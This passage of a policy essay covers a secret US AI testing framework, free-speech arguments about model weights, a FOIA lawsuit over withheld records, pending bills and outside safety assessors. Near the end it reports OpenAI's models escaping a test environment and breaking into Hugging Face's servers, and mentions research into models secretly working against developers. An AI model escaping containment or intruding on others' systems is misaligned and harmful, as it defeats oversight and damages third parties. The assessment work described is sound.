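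Free speech claims are less predictable. The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap* argues that people use models to find and express ideas, so a government that can switch a model off might suppress opinions it dislikes. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that limits on dangerous models target what the models do, and that courts have allowed such limits even on source code, which expresses far more than model weights do. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as pure speech, so the government would need very strong reasons to restrict them.

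In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) suggests building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what these protections can look like. In that case, the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the ban was justified. An AI agency under the same rules could still block a model, but only briefly unless it convinced a judge.

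A broad victory for the speech argument could also harm ordinary AI regulation. If courts held that every output of a model is protected speech, a company might challenge a law that makes it explain a low score from a résumé tool. A rejected applicant would lose more from such a ruling than from any secrecy about frontier models.

### The lawsuit over the framework

For now, the main legal challenge to the secrecy of the US framework is a request for documents. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group also wants to know who takes part, on what terms and under what legal authority, but it does not ask for the classified benchmark or thresholds. It argues that Congress can't oversee a program it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies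 can't know why they were left out.

Protect Democracy also wanted the records released before Congress voted on extending legal protections for companies that share information about software flaws. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September. The White House had launched Gold Eagle in July as a clearinghouse for such information.

A broad coalition wants the framework published. The Center for American Progress, Common Cause and the conservative Americans for Prosperity all signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors new technology, told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

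The government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes its letter of 30 October. The agencies found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

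- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of the government's legal authority. Here the government cited only the exemption for deliberations and legal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government cited national security, the cybersecurity law and confidential business information, because it had drawn the names from the companies' customer lists.

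Some of this withholding is reasonable, since a developer's customer list is a normal business secret and officials need to be able to discuss a draft order frankly. The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The national security exemption applies only to classified records, and a White House official reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, but they would have to explain what changed. Also, the exemption for deliberations generally doesn't cover a final policy that an agency applies to other people.

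The list of withheld records includes messages about trusted partners dated from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was still clearing partners eleven weeks after it lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling yet on the government's reasons for withholding them. *Milner* narrowed one exemption, but the government has relied on four others for these records.

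Secrecy also makes a possible extension of the framework harder to judge. In August The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering applying the framework to open models, which anyone can download. This would be spread if those models are less able to attack networks than the closed ones, but if they are equally able, the framework would still be addressing its original danger. Outsiders would need to know what triggers the framework to tell which is the case.

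Congress may get the framework before Protect Democracy does, because the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who implemented the executive order, is leaving, and that Democrats will control Congress from January. Their committee chairs can then subpoena the framework, though the White House could resist.

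### Federal bills and outside assessors

Two federal bills would put some of the process into law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Texas Republican Nate Moran, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Its threshold is based on what a model can do, an approach that thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, considers tricky to write but excellent in theory. As De Mooy describes them, both bills would mainly produce information, and neither would clearly let a developer appeal an order like the one in June. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first.

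The Cato Institute wants Congress to act even though it dislikes licensing. But a law would risk making the review permanent, so a bill with weak safeguards could be worse than an informal program that the next president can end.

Companies have begun to let outsiders publish more about their models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had released a 37-page report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Protect Democracy cites this as evidence that prompt disclosure is possible and useful. The case is a fair comparison for disclosing how a review works, but less so for disclosing the test questions.

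OpenAI has since agreed to let four organizations study its systems from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. OpenAI plans to publish reports from this work, partly to meet a commitment to independent assessment under an agreement with the White House.

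These reports could make it harder for officials to exaggerate the danger of a harmless model or for a company to play down the danger of a risky one. But OpenAI decides whom to admit and what they can see, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four projects covers the government's classified test or its choice of trusted partners.
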